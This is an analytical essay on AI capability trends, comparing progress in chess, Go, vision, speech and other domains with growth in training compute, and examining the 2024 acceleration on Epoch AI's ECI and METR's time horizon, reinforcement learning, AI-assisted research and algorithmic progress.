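Computer chess has the longest record. Players and programs have Elo ratings, which are relative and depend only on the results of their games. A player rated 100 points above an opponent should score about 64%, counting draws as half a win. The scale may have a practical ceiling, which ChessBase's *Will Elo 4000 ever be exceeded?* places near 4,000.

Computer chess ratings have risen in nearly a straight line. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, fitted one line to programs from 1957 to 2019 and found a gain of 37.6 points a year. Their data come from games against people until 2006 and from games between programs afterwards, and this change of source could hide a small break. The Swedish Chess Computer Association tests programs on standard hardware and keeps its own list. Our World in Data's *Highest chess rating ever achieved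 by computers* (2024) draws on that list for a series from 1985 to 2023. Grace found fairly smooth progress of 50 points a year on the Swedish list between 1985 and 2007.

The only event that stands out near 2010 is a jump in the top Swedish computer chess rating in 2008. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* estimates that the jump was equal to four years of extra progress. The Swedish rating association had moved to faster computers, which raised the average program by 120 points, and a much stronger program, Deep Rybka 3, took the lead at the same time. Another ratings list, which had not changed its hardware, also showed a large jump. The ratings Grace collected barely improved over the next few years, so 2008 looks more like a one-time jump than the start of a faster trend. Neither Rybka nor the new computers had anything to do with the growth in training compute.

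Deep learning came to chess late. By 2017, when DeepMind's AlphaZero learned the game by playing against itself, programs were already far better than any person. Adrien (2024) reported that in late 2024 the neural network program LC0 was rated 3,582 on the Swedish list and its rival Stockfish 3,586, so deep learning had not opened a visible gap between the two. Adrien describes Stockfish as essentially a brute-force program, although by then it also used a small neural network to judge positions.

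People often use chess as an example of continuous progress in AI, but the inputs to chess programs also grew steadily. Thompson and colleagues found that the programs used 38% more computing power during play each year, or 0.14 OOMs. This rate is close to the growth in training compute before 2010 and far below the growth after it. Each tenfold increase in computing power went with a gain of 242 points, so growth at 0.14 OOMs a year accounts for about 34 of the 37.6 points gained annually. The chess record therefore does not show what happens to a capability when its inputs surge.

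### Go

Go players measure differences in strength in stones, the number of extra pieces a weaker player needs at the start for an even game. Grace estimates that Go programs improved by about one stone a year for three decades up to 2013. The pace was uneven over short periods. In a prize contest that ran until 2000, the winning programs' handicap fell from seventeen stones to thirteen in one year, and at another point it did not fall for three years. From 2009 to 2013, Zen19, a leading program, improved by close to one rank a year on a public server.

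Nothing in that record changes in 2010. The major event came in 2016, when DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. In 1997, the astrophysicist Piet Hut had told the *New York Times* that it might take a hundred years or more for a computer to beat people at Go. Grace's series stop three years before the match, so they can't show how many stones AlphaGo gained over the old trend. *Discontinuous progress in technological trends* reports that AI Impacts put recent Go programs on its list of possible discontinuities to check, on the condition that researchers adjust the ratings for hardware.

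The adjustment matters because AlphaGo used a very large amount of computing power for its time. Thompson and colleagues estimate that it used roughly 7,500 times as much against Lee as IBM's Deep Blue used to defeat the chess champion Garry Kasparov. They also found that a tenfold increase in computing power was worth about 246 Elo points in Go, almost the same as in chess. AlphaGo's training compute was also far above the ordinary trend, so in Go a jump in capability came with a jump in inputs, but five or six years after the general break in training compute.

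### Progress outside machine learning

Grace's six domains are Boolean satisfiability, game playing, factoring, physics simulation, operations research and machine learning. Four of these have little to do with training neural networks, so they can serve as a rough control group. If they also sped up around 2010, the cause must have been something other than deep learning.

One of them, Boolean satisfiability (SAT), did speed up. SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true. Grace compared the best times at contests in 2007, 2009 and 2011. For the harder randomly generated problems, solving times fell by 23% a year in the first two years and 45% a year in the next two. For the easier ones, the rate rose from 6% to 31%. This looks like a break in 2009, but with only three contests it is easy to find an acceleration close to any date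 one has in mind.

The others show no clear break. The largest number factored grew from about 20 digits in the 1970s to 222 by the end of Grace's data, or around 5.5 digits a year. The pace was steady, but the later records took about 10,000 times as much processor time as those of 1990. In operations research, some programs for planning problems with whole-number variables roughly doubled in speed each year from the late 1980s to about 2010. The physics results mostly cover earlier decades. Grace cautions that people picked several of these examples because they had improved quickly.

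Overall, she found that progress tends to be incremental and fairly smooth on the scale of years. In machine learning, she saw steeply diminishing gains in percentage accuracy, though progress in some vision tasks had recently been faster. She also warned that progress that slows on one measure always accelerates on another, so the choice of unit can reverse the conclusion. Her report came out in December 2013, a year after AlexNet's win, and AI Impacts later added a note that machine learning had visibly progressed faster since then. The report is therefore good evidence of continuity before deep learning spread, but weak evidence of it afterward.

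### The records side by side

| Domain | Years covered | Break or none | Date | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification | 2010–2017 | Jump, then a steeper slope | 2012 | Strong for the jump; fair for the slope, with only two earlier contests |
| Object detection | 2013–2014 | Score nearly doubled | 2014 | Weak; two contests |
| Telephone speech | 1995–2017 | Steeper slope after a stall | About 2011 | Strong against the 2000s; absent against the 1990s |
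| Parsing | 1989–2017 | Slightly faster at most | After 2012 | Weak; tests differ |
| Translation | 2008–2009 | Cannot tell | – | None |
| Chess | 1957–2019 | One jump, no lasting change of slope | 2008 | Strong |
| Go | 1980s–2013, plus the 2016 match | Probable jump | About 2016 | Fair; no single series crosses the date |
| SAT solving | 2007–2011 | Faster | 2009 | Weak; three contests |
| Factoring | 1970s–2010 | None | – | Fair |

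Image and speech recognition provide good evidence of a clear break. In a 2013 email that Grace reproduces, Yann LeCun, who had pioneered the type of network AlexNet used, wrote that AlexNet's result had stunned the whole field of computer vision. His explanation ties the result to computing power. He said the method was old and the team had succeeded because an extremely efficient GPU program let it train a model in about a week on a single machine and spend eight months trying variations.

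The evidence for continuity covers more kinds of problem than the evidence for a break, and in chess it spans more than sixty years. Even AlexNet counts as a modest jump by AI Impacts' standards. But much of this evidence comes from programs that did not use the rapidly growing amounts of training compute, or from years before that growth had gone far. It is better evidence that AI as a whole did not change all at once than that deep learning made little difference where people used it.

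The clearest breaks in trend came when large neural networks were applied to a particular task. This happened in about 2011 for speech recognition, 2012 for image classification, about 2014 for object detection and about 2016 for Go. In chess, it happened in 2017 with no obvious change in the ratings trend. An average over these domains would bend gradually over several years, not sharply in 2010.

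## What does the faster progress in capabilities since 2024 show?

Researchers have much better general records of capability for the years since 2023 than for the years around 2010. The ECI and METR's time horizon each put many tasks on one scale, and progress on both sped up in 2024. Training compute, the best-known input, kept growing at about its usual rate, so the mismatch is the reverse of the one in 2010.

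### How the two scales work

A single benchmark can't show differences in ability among models that fail every question, or among models that answer every question correctly. To compare models across a wider range of ability, Epoch AI combines about 40 benchmarks into one scale, using the scores of around 200 models. The method uses the same S-shaped curve as the mathematics index in the first section, but assigns a difficulty and slope to each benchmark instead of each question.

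Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 130 and a slope of 0.2 (both figures are invented). Models with capabilities of 120, 130 and 140 should score about 12%, 50% and 88%. Models at 150 and 160 should score 98% and 99.8%, too close to tell the models apart. A harder benchmark with a difficulty of 155 and the same slope would give those two models 27% and 73%. The scores of models tested on both benchmarks fix the distance between the two difficulties, so the scale can also compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark.

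The method assumes that one number can describe a model's capability, an assumption Epoch AI accepts is too simple. Developers can also tune a model to do well on particular tests without improving it in general. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, also objects to all such measures on the grounds that a point may not represent the same amount of capability everywhere on the scale.

METR estimates a model's time horizon by first timing people with relevant expertise on each task (*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, 2025). It then fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time. The horizon is the human time at which that chance is 50%. GPT-4 had a horizon of about 5 minutes in March 2023, and GPT-5 had one of 2.3 hours in August 2025. These times indicate how difficult the tasks are, and the model may finish much sooner.

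The estimates become less certain at the top of the scale, because METR has few tasks left that the newest models fail. For Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, the estimate was 4.8 hours, with an interval from 1.8 to 20 hours. Growth rates are more reliable than single values. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the trend while allowing for errors in the human completion times. Such errors could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. METR may also have used more skilled people for the harder tasks, which could change the growth rate itself, but this possible bias remains untested.

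### Testing for an acceleration

In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*, Epoch AI looked for a change of pace in four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, the mathematics index, and an index built from WeirdML V2, a benchmark in which models write code for unusual machine-learning problems. Epoch fitted eight curves to each measure, y, as a function of time, t.

| Curve | Form | What it implies |
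|---|---|---|
| Global linear | y = a + bt | A constant pace |
| Reasoning split | One line for reasoning models, another for the rest | A jump and a change of slope |
| Piecewise linear | A line with at most one break | A possible change of slope |
| Log-augmented linear | y = a + t(b + c ln t) | Slow acceleration |
| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² | A pace that rises steadily |
| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)ᵖ, with p > 1 | Acceleration set by p |
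| Exponential | y = a + beᶜᵗ | A pace that grows by a fixed percentage |
| Hyperbolic | y = a + b/(t₀ − t) | Infinite capability at date t₀ |

A flexible curve can match old data closely and still predict badly, so Epoch AI scored the curves on their forecasts. The researchers fitted each curve to the data up to a cut-off date and measured its errors over the following six months. They then moved the cut-off forward by one observation and repeated the test. For the ECI, the first cut-off was June 2024. They also tried four ways of preparing the data, such as keeping only record-setting models or only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and reached the same broad conclusions each time.

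The ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index all gave strong evidence that progress had accelerated rather than followed a single straight line from 2023. Across the three measures, the best predictions came from fitting separate trends to reasoning models and other models, with reasoning models making a one-off jump and then improving two to three times as fast. On any one measure, however, several smoothly accelerating curves predicted about as well. The data therefore support faster progress more firmly than they support a sudden break, and they don't pin down the new growth rate.

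Later data also support this. Using ECI scores from September 2026, Epoch AI found that the best score rose by 6 points a year among non-reasoning models and by 14 points a year among reasoning models, the first of which, OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, were released in September 2024. At that date, the trend line for reasoning models is 4.7 points above the line for non-reasoning models, a gap equal to about nine months of progress at the slower rate. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 in June 2026, which the non-reasoning trend would not reach until 2029.

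### When the break came

Epoch AI had earlier tried to date the change from the data alone. Its best estimate for the ECI was 8 April 2024, when growth rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year. For METR's time horizon, it found a smaller acceleration of 40% in October 2024. The ECI analysis used only 17 record-setting models. When Epoch resampled the data, a two-line fit scored better than a single line in 80% to 90% of trials, depending on how heavily the score penalised extra parameters.

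The April 2024 estimate for the break is compatible with a change that began with reasoning models, even though o1-preview came out five months later and the estimate's 90% interval, from March 2023 to August 2024, ends before that release. The analysis required the two lines to meet at the break. If capability jumped in September and then grew faster, a fit that allows no jump has to place the bend earlier. In Epoch AI's later analysis, for example, the two lines cross in early February 2024, seven months before o1-preview.

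METR's successive estimates of the doubling time have also fallen. The first two rows below come from METR (2026) and the last from *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

| Record | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| From 2023, as of January 2026 | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| November 2026 update | About 3.6 months | 10 times |

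METR changed its tasks between these estimates, which may explain part of the difference. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, divided the older record into periods and found a more gradual change, with doubling times of about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025.

### Where the gains are concentrated

The fourth measure in Epoch AI's report, WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted its scores best. The benchmark gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setting that developers have not focused on in recent training. It also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a real break in the trend could be hard to detect.

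*WeirdML Time Horizons* converts the same benchmark to METR's unit and finds a doubling time of 4.8 months from June 2023 to February 2026. The horizon rose from 1.9 hours for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 to 6.2 hours for o1-preview in September. It then doubled only about every six and a half months, no faster than in the year before that rise. Each figure has a wide uncertainty interval, but on this benchmark reasoning models seem to have produced a one-time increase rather than a steeper trend.

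Epoch AI warns that the measures showing a clear acceleration draw heavily on mathematics and programming. Developers have targeted both fields, and a computer can check whether answers in them are right. Progress may not have sped up as much on tasks without such a check, so a "general" index may overstate how broad the acceleration is.

METR's November update included some tasks of that kind. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results show how good the models were in 2026 but are little evidence of how fast they had improved. Kinniment and colleagues did find progress on tasks that are hard to score, but nobody has tracked performance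 on such tasks for long enough to test for a break in 2024.

### Training compute kept its old pace

While progress in capabilities sped up, frontier training compute kept growing at its trend rate of 5x a year, and growth in the supply of new chips slowed. According to Epoch AI, the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grew about 6x in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024.

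The training figure is a six-year average, so it could obscure a modest change. But if returns to compute had stayed the same, training compute would have had to grow about 35-fold a year to produce the new ECI trend, and growth that fast would be hard to miss. If compute instead grew at a steady 0.7 OOMs a year, each tenfold increase came with about 9 ECI points before reasoning models and about 20 afterwards.

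Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used about three times as much training compute as GPT-4, though the estimate is rough and the true multiple could be around ten. The frontier trend implied nearly fifty times as much for a model released 29 months after GPT-4. GPT-5 still scored 24 points higher than GPT-4 on the ECI.

### What the training figure leaves out

Developers train reasoning models partly by reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts many problems and the training procedure strengthens whatever led to success. RL follows pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text. Because RL began as a small share of total training compute, it could grow very quickly without raising the total much. If a developer raises RL from 1% of pretraining compute to 10%, RL compute grows tenfold while the total rises by only 9%. Another tenfold rise makes RL compute equal to pretraining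 compute and increases the total by 82%.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, used about 10% as much compute for RL as for pretraining. For xAI's Grok 4, released three months later, it assumes a figure between 10% and the 100% that xAI's launch presentation implied. These are informed guesses, since neither company has published a full account of its training.

The clearest comparison is between V3, a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, and R1, the reasoning model DeepSeek trained from it. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took only 18% more compute in total than V3. R1 came out less than a month after V3 and scored 139.7 on the ECI against V3's 133.1, a gain equal to about a year of progress at the earlier rate.

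Some of R1's advantage comes from computation at the time of use. A reasoning model writes out many intermediate steps before it answers, so each answer takes more computation, which training totals don't include. Epoch AI tests several models at settings that allow a lot of this extra computation, such as Claude Opus 4.5 with a thinking budget of 32,000 tokens (fragments of words). Chess programs relied on computation at the time of use long before reasoning models did.

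Epoch AI notes that developers began using more RL, more computation per answer and written-out reasoning within the same few months. Trend data can't separate the effects of these changes. Chip sales help little, because the same chips can train models or run them.

RL may also have sped up progress temporarily, much as the earlier compute overhang temporarily sped up growth in training compute. RL compute can grow faster than total compute only until it makes up most of the total. Greenblatt had seen reasonable arguments that a large increase in RL might bring time horizons of 8 hours by August 2025. GPT-5's horizon was well short of that, and he saw progress about 50% faster than the historical rate, without very large jumps.

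### AI help with AI research

Another input is the work AI systems do to develop their successors. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside study of this. METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times.

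The main measurement was Anthropic's internal version of the ECI, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other ways of analysing the scores gave 1.1 to 2.9. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration and that other factors mattered more at the start. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check that attribution.

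The timing means this can't explain the break in 2024. METR's comparison period begins in March 2024, so it already includes the first year of reasoning models. Any doubling since October 2025 would be a second acceleration.

A second acceleration is less clear across all developers. METR's estimate fell to 1.4 when it included models from all of them. Epoch AI describes the ECI frontier as a straight line from September 2024 to June 2026, and in its simulations the underlying method could detect a doubling of pace within two to three months. Part of Anthropic's gain also came from catching up. On Epoch AI's public scores, its best model was about 3 points behind the leader at the end of September 2025 and held the lead in June 2026. Closing that gap accounted for a fifth of Anthropic's gain over the period.

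If the doubling is real, AI must be speeding up researchers by much more than a factor of two, as Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Epoch AI's figures can illustrate her reasoning. Training compute grows fivefold each year, and better software cuts the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of about 6 each year. Together these add 0.70 + 0.78 = 1.48 orders of magnitude of progress a year. For that total to double without faster growth in compute, software would have to contribute 2.26 orders of magnitude a year, or 2.9 times its old rate.

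Researchers also need computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter about equally, in a model where output grows with the square root of each. Tripling output through labour alone then takes nine times as much labour, which she raises to roughly ten because ideas become harder to find. This estimate depends heavily on the square-root assumption. If a lack of experiments quickly limited the value of extra labour, even ten times as much labour might not be enough.

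There is less direct evidence on researchers' productivity. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that each engineer contributed 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026) infers from the same figure that coding agents alone more than doubled researchers' effective output, though others at METR disagree. If output only doubled, the gain would be far below METR's estimate and, in the model above, would speed up overall progress by only about 20%.

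Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, treats the Anthropic findings as evidence against the strongest claims that a shortage of compute for experiments must hold back progress. Labour had begun to grow faster and compute had not, yet progress still sped up. He thinks such a shortage could still matter later. He also attributes part of the recent speed-up to RL, which let the same research effort produce more progress.

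### A late result of 2010 or a regime of its own?

The faster progress since 2024 may be a late result of the rise in spending after 2010. RL works by strengthening a model's successes, so it can't learn from a problem the model never solves. Developers therefore had to build capable models first. DeepSeek's V3 took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP of pretraining, nearly seven million times as much as AlexNet. If training compute had kept growing at its pre-2010 rate, milestone systems would have reached that scale around 2070. On this account, the extra spending paid for the models that made reasoning training worthwhile, and the benefit appeared in general capability measures about fourteen years later. This also makes it easier to explain why smoothly accelerating curves fit well, since the account doesn't require a separate event in 2024.

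But the compute record shows nothing unusual in 2024. At the start of that year, a forecaster who knew the compute trend perfectly and assumed the same returns to compute would have predicted about 6 ECI points a year, which was far too low. R1's gain came with very little extra compute. The acceleration is also clearest on tasks where a computer can check the answers, which is the pattern a new training method of this kind would produce. More pretraining alone would probably have spread the gains more evenly.

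These accounts can both be right about causes. Scale made reasoning models possible, and the new method determined when and where progress sped up. But 2024 still looks like the start of a new relationship between inputs and capabilities. Developers had been adding compute faster since 2010, and in 2024 they began to get more capability from each further tenfold increase.

That is still weaker than having found a method that can reach AGI. One test is whether the faster pace outlasts the growth in RL's share of compute. If RL had already matched pretraining in Grok 4 by July 2025, xAI could gain little more by shifting compute towards it. But the ECI frontier stayed on its steeper trend for another eleven months, and METR's latest doubling time is shorter than its January estimate. Other developers may have had more room to expand RL, or AI help with research may have begun to sustain the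 pace as the gains from expanding RL faded.

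## Why might a sharp change in inputs leave only a faint mark on capabilities?

There is good support for the idea that compute has diminishing returns, with each step forward taking about ten times as much as the last. Many people conclude from this that even a surge in compute should produce only steady progress, but that doesn't follow.

### A logarithm does not hide a break

Suppose capability S rises by k points with each tenfold increase in training compute C, so that S = k log₁₀ C. If compute grows exponentially, S rises in a straight line whose slope is k times the growth rate of compute. When that growth rate rose from 0.17 to 0.63 OOMs a year around 2010, the line should have become 3.7 times as steep. In chess, Thompson and colleagues found a gain of 242 Elo points per tenfold increase in compute, so progress would go from 41 points a year to 152.

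They found similar straight lines outside games. In weather forecasting, the error in three-day temperature forecasts fell by about a third of a degree Fahrenheit with each tenfold increase in computing power. In protein folding, scores rose by 6.7 points on a 100-point scale with each tenfold increase, though they had data for only five programs.

Regressions of this kind probably overstate k. Algorithms improved over the same years as hardware, so k includes some of their contribution. The team behind Deep Blue expected about 200 Elo points from a tenfold increase in speed, somewhat less than 242. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, avoided the problem by keeping the algorithm fixed. He trained about 200 versions of AlphaZero to play Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two sides of a board. Over most of the range, a tenfold increase in training compute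 added 500 Elo points. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) describes the same straight-line pattern in Connect Four and Pentago.

### How algorithmic progress dilutes the change

Better algorithms also raise capability, and halving the compute needed for a given performance has the same effect as doubling compute. The formula then becomes S = k(log C + log A), where A is algorithmic efficiency, and the slope is k times the sum of the two growth rates. Suppose algorithms add a steady 0.5 OOMs a year. A 3.7-fold increase in the growth rate of compute then raises the sum from 0.67 to 1.13 OOMs a year, so total progress speeds up only 1.7-fold.

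The 0.5 is an assumption, but it is close to published estimates. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) estimates that language-model algorithms became 2.1 times as efficient each year between 2012 and 2023. It compares this with an earlier estimate of 2.83 times by Ho and colleagues, and cites a finding that the compute needed to match AlexNet fell 44-fold from 2012 to 2019. Epoch AI's current figure is about 6 times a year.

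| Source of the algorithmic rate | Algorithms (OOMs a year) | Total before 2010 | Total after 2010 | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No algorithmic progress | 0 | 0.17 | 0.63 | 3.7 |
| Matching AlexNet, 2012–2019 | 0.23 | 0.40 | 0.86 | 2.1 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 0.32 | 0.49 | 0.95 | 1.9 |
| Ho and colleagues | 0.45 | 0.62 | 1.08 | 1.7 |
| Assumed rate | 0.50 | 0.67 | 1.13 | 1.7 |
| Epoch AI, recent | 0.78 | 0.95 | 1.41 | 1.5 |

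Dilution makes the break look proportionally smaller but doesn't remove it. Algorithms would have to become about 135 times as efficient every year to reduce the speedup in total progress to 20%, and all of these estimates are far lower. The absolute change in slope stays at 0.46k points a year, because steady algorithmic progress adds the same amount to the slope in both periods.

The estimates all describe years after 2012, and algorithms may have improved more slowly before then. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) propose a model in which researchers discover better algorithms by running experiments, so experimental compute determines how fast algorithms improve. In the long run, algorithmic efficiency grows in proportion to experimental compute. If experimental compute sped up as much as training compute did in 2010, algorithmic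 progress would also speed up 3.7-fold and would not dilute the effect of the faster growth in training compute.

They chose this assumption partly for simplicity, and it leaves out researchers' labour. They also took as given that METR's time horizon grows at a constant rate, but its growth has since sped up without faster growth in training compute, so the two growth rates cannot always be proportional.

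Experiments by Gundlach and colleagues suggest that algorithmic progress depends on compute. They removed modern improvements from a small language model, one at a time and together, and measured how much more compute it then needed. In total, the improvements they tested reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of ten. Most of the historical gain they could account for came from replacing LSTMs, an older design for processing sequences, with transformers, and from better balancing model size against the amount of training data. Both changes help more at larger scale, so small models gained far less from the past decade's algorithms than large ones.

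If half of the assumed 0.5 OOMs a year of algorithmic progress depended on growth in compute and the other half would have happened anyway, algorithms would have added about 0.32 OOMs a year before 2010. Total progress would then have sped up 2.3-fold, so the 1.7-fold estimate is probably too low.

Algorithmic progress may also have been too uneven for a change in inputs to show clearly in capabilities. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the move to transformers made training about 77 times as efficient at 2017 compute levels, which is about as much as four years of the extra growth in compute after 2010. A few gains of that size, in the wrong years, could easily obscure a change in the capability trend.

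### Other ways to lose the signal

A speed-up of about twofold should still be visible in a good record, so dilution can't fully explain a faint change. Four other explanations predict different patterns.

| Explanation | Expected capability record | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Falling returns | A burst of progress after 2010 that fades | Smaller gains per tenfold increase as developers scale up one method |
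| Thresholds and delays | Little change for years, then abrupt gains | Scores that stay at chance level until models reach some scale |
| Compute was not the limit before 2010 | A smaller speed-up than compute growth implies | Old methods that improve little with modern amounts of compute |
| Spending concentrated in a few runs | Breaks only on tasks that received large runs | Total AI compute growing more slowly than the compute of milestone runs |

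### Falling returns

Even if returns fall faster than the logarithm implies, with each tenfold increase in training compute adding fewer points than the last, progress still had to speed up 3.7-fold right after the break, leaving algorithms aside. Training compute did not visibly jump in 2010, so a small increase added about as much just after the break as just before it, and those increases began to arrive 3.7 times as fast. Falling returns could only shrink that speedup later.

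Gradually diminishing returns could take a long time to offset a surge in compute. If the capability gain from each tenfold increase in compute halved with every three orders of magnitude (an invented rate), progress would take about nine years to slow to its old pace. To hide the break completely, returns would have to drop abruptly in the same year that growth in compute rose. This would be a strange coincidence unless the surge caused the drop, perhaps because developers with plenty of compute took less care to use it well.

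Studies of returns show little sign of so large a fall. In chess, a straight line accounts for 88% of the variation in ratings across 31 programs, over a period when computing power rose about a hundred-million-fold. In Go, a straight line accounts for only 49% of the variation across 104 programs. Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, to hold the algorithms roughly constant. The logarithm of the time horizon rose almost in a straight line over about four orders of magnitude of compute, with some levelling off at the top. Part of the levelling off may be because Meta trained every size of Llama on the same body of text, and the fit improved when the researchers corrected for this.

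The largest regression, in Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson's *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026), covers 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It relates compute to scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, controlling for release period and developer. A tenfold increase in compute raised the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.79, enough to take a model from 50% to 69%. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier to compute. Their data mostly predate reasoning models, which improved considerably without much more training compute. Over the period studied, though, developers were still getting large returns from scale.

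### Thresholds and delays

In Jones's experiments with Hex, programs played no better than random until training compute passed a minimum, which rose fourfold each time he made the board one cell wider. Once a program played perfectly, more compute did not improve its play. A break in the growth of compute would have had an obvious effect on play between these two levels and no visible effect outside them.

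Language models appear to have similar thresholds. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) lists abilities found in larger models but not in smaller ones. GPT-3, for example, could hardly do three-digit addition until OpenAI trained a version with about 2 × 10²² FLOP. Of the 22 abilities for which the paper gives a single compute figure, 20 appeared between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP.

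These figures imply that for most of the decade after the break, models would have scored at chance level on these tests however fast compute was growing. The trend for ordinary milestone systems started at about 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP in 2010 and would have reached 10²² only in late 2021, although the largest models got there sooner.

The thresholds may partly reflect how researchers score answers. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises an argument by Schaeffer and colleagues that abilities seem to appear suddenly because researchers use all-or-nothing metrics. Suppose a correct answer needs ten symbols in a row, and the model gets each one right with the same probability. If that probability rises from 50% to 80%, 90% and 95%, the share of fully correct answers rises from 0.1% to 11%, 35% and 60%. The score can therefore hardly change for a long time while the underlying skill improves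 smoothly.

Wei and colleagues had already found that models improved on a smoother measure while their scores were still at chance. They did not think this fully explained the jumps, because jumps also appear on multiple-choice tasks, where partial credit isn't an issue. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) describes a reply by Du and colleagues, who found that abilities appear once a model's error in predicting text falls to a certain level, and that this threshold remains under a continuous metric.

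Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found evidence for a position between these two. They trained small models to add long numbers, repeating the training from hundreds of random starting points. At some sizes, runs that differed only in their starting point split into two groups, one that learned the skill and one that failed. The chance of success rose gradually with model size, even where the most common result jumped. The split remained when the researchers used a continuous measure. Since developers usually train only one model at the largest scale, the year an ability is first recorded may depend partly on luck.

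For the 2010 break, a threshold in the score matters as much as a threshold in the skill, because tests cannot register progress below either one. But thresholds hide a break only if they cluster above the level that compute had reached. If they were spread evenly along the logarithm of compute, models would pass them 3.7 times as often after the break, and a count of new abilities would clearly show the change. The cluster between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP is weak evidence for such a pattern, because developers were training their largest models in that range when Wei and colleagues made their list. Researchers had little reason to test those models on skills that much smaller ones had already mastered.

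### When compute was not the limit

Good methods may have been the scarce input before 2010. If so, progress would have come mainly from new ideas, and the old trend in capabilities would be weak evidence about returns to compute. If ideas had been improving systems faster than compute growth of 0.17 OOMs a year could, a later switch to compute-driven progress would change the pace by much less than 3.7-fold.

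Chess offers some support for this. Thompson and colleagues cite a calculation that a modern chess program would have played at Garry Kasparov's level on a single 1994 PC processor. Deep Blue needed far more computing power to reach that level a few years later. Programmers in 1994 had enough hardware for a world-class program but did not know how to write it.

Language models allow a more direct test, since researchers can give an old method more compute. When Gundlach and colleagues did this with LSTMs, they fell further behind modern transformers as the models grew. LSTMs needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. Extra compute therefore improved capabilities less before developers had a method that used it well.

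Image recognition fits this explanation less well. If LeCun was right about AlexNet, a shortage of compute had been holding back an existing method. The compute overhang before 2010 is consistent with both explanations. Researchers may have left computing power unused because their methods couldn't benefit from it, or because they hadn't noticed that some of them could.

### Money in a few large runs

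The 2010 break appears in the compute used for individual milestone systems, but most AI systems were not milestones. If researchers in a field kept using small amounts of compute, we would not expect progress in that field to have sped up.

Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, distinguish scaling laws from production functions. A scaling law describes how one model's performance on one task depends on the compute used to train it. A production function describes how the whole field's output depends on all its computing power and researchers. They use Y = A·K^0.2·L^0.8, where Y is output, K is computing power, L is the number of researchers and A is productivity, which covers more than algorithmic efficiency. They set the exponents from the share of income that research organisations pay to staff, instead of fitting them to the record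 of AI progress. The typical exponent in a scaling law is about 0.1, so a tenfold increase in compute multiplies performance by about 1.3 in a scaling law, compared with about 1.6 for output in the production function.

The break would also be visible with an exponent of 0.2. Growth in computing power of 0.17 OOMs a year would add about 8% a year to output, and growth of 0.63 OOMs would add about 34%. But this applies only if the field's total computing power grew as fast as the computing power used in its milestone runs, and Douglas and Verstyuk's series for K does not show that surge. They estimate K from US spending on computers of all kinds and assume that AI's share of it stayed constant.

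They doubt that assumption themselves. Nvidia's revenue equaled 3% of US investment in computer equipment in 2010 and 18% in 2022. If this ratio tracks AI's share of computing, that share grew sixfold in twelve years, or about 16% a year. Over much the same period, spending on each milestone run more than tripled every year. The comparison is crude, since Nvidia also sells chips for video games and its chips deliver more computation per dollar than most. But the gap is so large that much of the surge probably came from developers putting more of their money into single runs.

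Recent language models also vary widely in compute. In data from Mertens and colleagues, models at the 95th percentile used 1,321 times as much compute as those at the 5th. By their estimate of returns, if a model at the higher level scored 50% on MMLU-Pro, an otherwise similar model at the lower level would score about 8%. The average of such a group is therefore a poor guide to what the largest runs have achieved.

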